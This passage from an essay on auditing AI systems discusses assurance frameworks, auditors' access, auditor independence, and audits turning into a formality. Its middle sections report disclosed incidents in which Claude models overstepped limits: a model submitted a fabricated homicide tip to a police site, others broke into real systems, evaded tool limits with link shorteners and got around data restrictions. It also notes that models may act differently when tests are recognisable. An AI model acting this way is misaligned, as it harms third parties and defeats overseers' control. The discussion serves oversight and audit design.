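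The interviews did reveal problems. A leader at the private firm said the business had pushed for the tagging tool because it wanted to show that it was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the tool was technically feasible. The team behind one of the systems had not adequately consulted its intended users, and the system never went into use. At the housing agency, an end user wanted to know how the model affected people further down the line but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on that system, and some knowledge of the early decisions was lost when the people who made them left.

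An auditor who examined only the outputs would probably have missed most of this. But interviews are a form of inquiry, the weakest of the PCAOB's four methods, and the researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documents. The trial therefore tested the half of the framework covering process much better than the half covering outcomes. An assessor with only this material might have to report inadequate access under a strict reading of the framework's scale.

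The trial also can't show how many problems the framework misses, because nobody knew in advance what was wrong with the two systems. A better test would give assessors the files of a system with ten known faults and count how many they find. If two teams did this separately, the test would also show whether they give the same grades, which three of the experts in the study doubted.

Those experts were six people who work or have worked in AI assurance, auditing or governance. The researchers found them through their own contacts and further recommendations. Three came from large financial services companies, two from a large car maker and one from a non-profit organisation. They gave their opinions after a ten-minute presentation. Most thought the framework was sound and usable, but one found it too high-level and another thought it suited general-purpose AI less well. Their answers can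 help improve the framework, but they are predictions by people who had not used it.

One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assurance, because internal teams know the business and the system better. The accounting firm PwC, which helped to fund the research, sells assurance services and so has a commercial interest in the method being adopted. Kim and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call their evidence exploratory. They also cite earlier research in which about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI came with no evidence that they were usable or effective, so even this small trial is more testing than most such tools have had.

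### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) provides a different kind of evidence, because the company went back and searched its own detailed records. It describes cases in which its model Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data, or used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool.

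In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form, writing that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the page did not describe a perpetrator.

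| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police, according to the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes a police statement that gives the dates of discovery and notification. Anthropic's report dates the notification to 8 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Nearly nine-tenths of the 81 days passed before Anthropic noticed the tip, so faster reporting would have shortened the delay only slightly.

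Anthropic and the police both had records of the tip for weeks without knowing that an AI system had made it up, so the delay was not due to a lack of records. Anthropic could still quote the model's exact words in October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) recounts that the police found the tip in the website's files, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators, after Anthropic told them about it.

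The police copy is still valuable as an independent record of what the model sent. Comparing the two accounts was possible only because both organisations had kept their records long enough. If the lender deleted its logs after 30 days, it could not investigate a mistake noticed on day 72.

Anthropic's instructions, which ABC News quotes, barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying anything or sending destructive content. They did not forbid submitting forms, so someone searching the transcripts for breaches of those instructions could easily have missed the tip. The lender would have a similar problem if it searched its letters only for the illnesses on its filter's word list. A search of old records therefore needs some criteria that do not come from the control being tested, such as whether the system sent anything to an outsider.

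Anthropic has since built tools that blocked all the described cases when it tested them. This is a necessary check, but Anthropic knew the cases when it built the tools, so the result is weak evidence that they would block actions nobody has thought of yet. Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This is probably the stronger protection in the meantime, because it does not require anyone to recognise a bad action.

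### How a search of 141,000 transcripts missed an incident

Even a company's deliberate search can go wrong, as an earlier investigation shows. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet.

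Anthropic first used an AI agent, for speed, to search about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff noticed the missed transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

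The lender's auditor would recognise this as a failure of completeness. The outside review was useful even before METR reported anything, because preparing the records for the review led staff to the missing set.

The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude for review. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

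Finding the four known incidents again is a good but small test of the search. By the formula for clean samples, finding four out of four is compatible at 95% confidence with a detection rate as low as 47%. All four incidents also came from tests built by the same partner, so they may resemble each other more than they resemble any the search missed. The conclusion also doesn't cover less serious events. Anthropic discovered the false police tip 19 days after publishing this report, but it considers the tip much less severe than the break-ins, so the two reports don't contradict each other.

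Anthropic also edited one of the transcripts to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and ran it again. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. A short incident summary would not have allowed this experiment. The company released the transcript so that others could examine it.

Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases, because Anthropic searched for particular kinds of behaviour and decided what to publish. A company that never searched its records would have nothing to disclose and might look safer. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight organisation, welcomed the voluntary disclosure of the October cases but argued that it showed the need for credible third-party verification.

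### What access each test needs

An outside auditor can do this verification only with enough access. The table sorts the tests from earlier sections by the access each requires at the lender.

| Access | Tests it permits | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Change a fact in a fictitious application, repeat a request, try to get a bad draft past the filter | Whether real decisions ran with the same settings |
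| Logs and configuration | Match decisions to guardrail events, compare the log with posted letters, check versions, rerun a past decision | Events that left no record |
| Model internals | Calculate attributions independently, search for weaknesses using the model's own signals, confirm which model ran | How the lender uses the output |
| Staff | Follow a case from form to letter, list who can switch off the filter, give officers reversed recommendations | Whether their answers are true, until the auditor checks them against records |

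These kinds of access cannot be ranked from least to most informative. An auditor with the log of the lender's filter but no view of the model could find out in an afternoon whether the filter was off for nine days in May, which a researcher could not learn from a full copy of the model.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than a system's outputs. A tester who can only send inputs and read outputs has to find failures largely by trial and error, and there are far too many possible inputs to try them all. The tester also can't examine the system's parts separately. If the lender's system returns no letter, the model may have refused to write one or the filter may have held it back, and these call for different tests. Explanations based only on inputs and outputs can mislead, and a tester with only these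 often can't tell what caused a failure or how to fix it.

With access to the model's internals, the tester can calculate which small changes to an input push the model towards a forbidden output. This usually finds weaknesses much faster than guessing. The tester can also retrain the model slightly to see whether an ability it seems to lack is only suppressed. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see what they call "outside-the-box" information, including the code, the documentation, details of the training data and the company's own test results.

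The case for giving auditors greater access is strongest for rare, severe failures and for systems that skilled attackers will target. For the lender, most of the gain would come from access to logs, configuration and staff. An auditor can discover that clause 4.2 was out of date without seeing the model's parameters. Internal access would help more in finding out what drove a recommendation, though even full access does not make a language model's reasons readable.

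Companies have good reasons for limiting auditors' access. Someone who copies a model's parameters can run it without the provider's guardrails or sell it to a competitor. Logs contain customers' personal data. An auditor may work for a rival next year, and staff have to spend time preparing everything the auditor sees. Some companies probably also fear what an auditor would find, but an outsider can't easily distinguish that fear from concern about security.

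Casper and colleagues reply that secure arrangements can meet many of these concerns. The provider could let auditors test the model's internals through an interface without giving them a copy of the model, or have them work in a secure room on its premises under a confidentiality agreement. Auditors in other industries already work with trade secrets. However, a provider that builds the interface also controls what auditors can see through it, so they should confirm that it connects to the model in use.

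### Who chooses, pays and answers for the auditor

Under Local Law 144, the employer chooses and pays the auditor. The city's rules exclude anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and anyone who has an employment relationship with, or a financial interest in, the employer or the tool's seller. The audit fee does not disqualify an auditor. An auditor who meets every condition in the rules may therefore still lose the client by reporting bad results.

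The best evidence on whether it matters who chooses and pays the auditor comes from pollution audits. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. In the comparison group, which kept this arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent measurements put the share at 59%.

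For the other plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had a second team repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Fairness is also harder to recheck than a chimney reading, because auditors must first agree on what "fair" means. But several of the lender's criteria are as easy to recheck as a chimney reading. For example, a second auditor can look up whether a cited clause was in force on a given date. A regulator could therefore use random assignment and repeat checks for those criteria before auditors agree on a definition of fairness.

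Liability mostly falls on the audited organisation. New York's fines apply to employers and employment agencies. A lender that relied on a careless audit could sue the auditor under their contract, though the contract may limit the damages. A refused applicant has no contract with the auditor and would usually have to pursue the lender. Financial auditors face more serious consequences, since investors can sometimes sue them and regulators can bar them from the profession.

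Under the AI Act, EU member states designate independent organisations, called "notified bodies", to assess whether certain systems comply. These bodies must normally carry liability insurance. Under Article 43, providers of Annex III systems other than biometric ones assess their own compliance, so no notified body will have to examine the lender's system before the provider sells it. Verma and colleagues describe a much larger role for notified bodies, listing employment, education and government services among the areas in which they assess systems.

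Accreditation is still limited. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against that standard, and national accreditation bodies can use it to check these certifiers. Also in 2025, ISACA, an association of IT auditors, introduced an AI auditing qualification for individuals. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can show that the lender has a procedure for reviewing refusals, but not that the refusal of 3 November was right. There appears to be no general licence for AI auditors comparable to that of financial auditors, so the companies that promised under the White House Accord to hire outside auditors will have to choose them without one.

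### Whether audits become a formality

Some critics doubt that better-qualified auditors would solve the problem. The accounting scholar Michael Power, whom Verma and colleagues quote, described auditing as "an active process of making things auditable". On this view, an audit changes an organisation by making it produce the kind of evidence that auditors can check, which need not be the same as making it work better. Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

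1. Auditors have limited time and access, so they mostly check what an organisation has documented.
2. The organisation knows this and produces the documents that auditors check.
3. A document can exist without a working control behind it.
4. An organisation can therefore pass audits while its controls fail.

The third premise is true. The lender's filter had a sound written description during the nine days it was off. In Anthropic's security tests, the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the internet connection was open.

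The evidence for the second premise is mixed. Verma and colleagues report that developers often regard documentation as slow, optional and unnecessary, so in many companies an auditor will find too few documents. That may change once a law requires particular documents. New York's experience suggests that organisations may avoid the audit instead of staging it. Kim and colleagues also worry about "performative compliance" and suggest publishing assurance reports regularly, so that a company's reputation depends on them. Local Law 144 already requires publication, but the students found reports from only 18 of 391 employers, so the rule probably needs to state clearly who must publish.

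The first premise describes a choice that auditors can change by using re-performance instead of relying on documents. The second review of the 32 New York companies and the repeated measurements in Gujarat are good examples, since both found problems that earlier checks had missed or hidden, but neither involved rerunning an AI system's decisions. The case for rerunning them at the lender rests mostly on the reasoning that a filter has failed if it lets through a prepared draft it should have blocked, regardless of what is in its documentation.

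Unannounced tests are harder to prepare for. The Comptroller's calls to the 311 line were a small example, revealing a fault that a written description of the complaints procedure would not have shown. Test applications should also look like ordinary ones, since a model may behave differently when a test is recognisable. But more inspections are not enough by themselves. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a later experiment in Gujarat in which regulators inspected randomly chosen plants about twice as often. Average pollution hardly fell, partly because regulators had already concentrated their own inspections on the worst polluters, and the extra inspections mostly found minor violations that regulators rarely punished. If the lender faces no consequences for failing a surprise test, it has little reason to fix the fault.

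An auditor can also compare the documents with what happened to people. An outsider's record can confirm an event, as the police website's copy of the false tip did. But waiting for outsiders to complain is a weak check, because the police did not know there was anything to complain about. The two complaints in New York were equally uninformative. At the lender, the auditor could write to a random sample of refused applicants, ask whether the stated reason matches their finances, and request a bank statement from those who say it does not. Some will not reply, and some will be wrong, but the lender cannot prepare their answers in advance.
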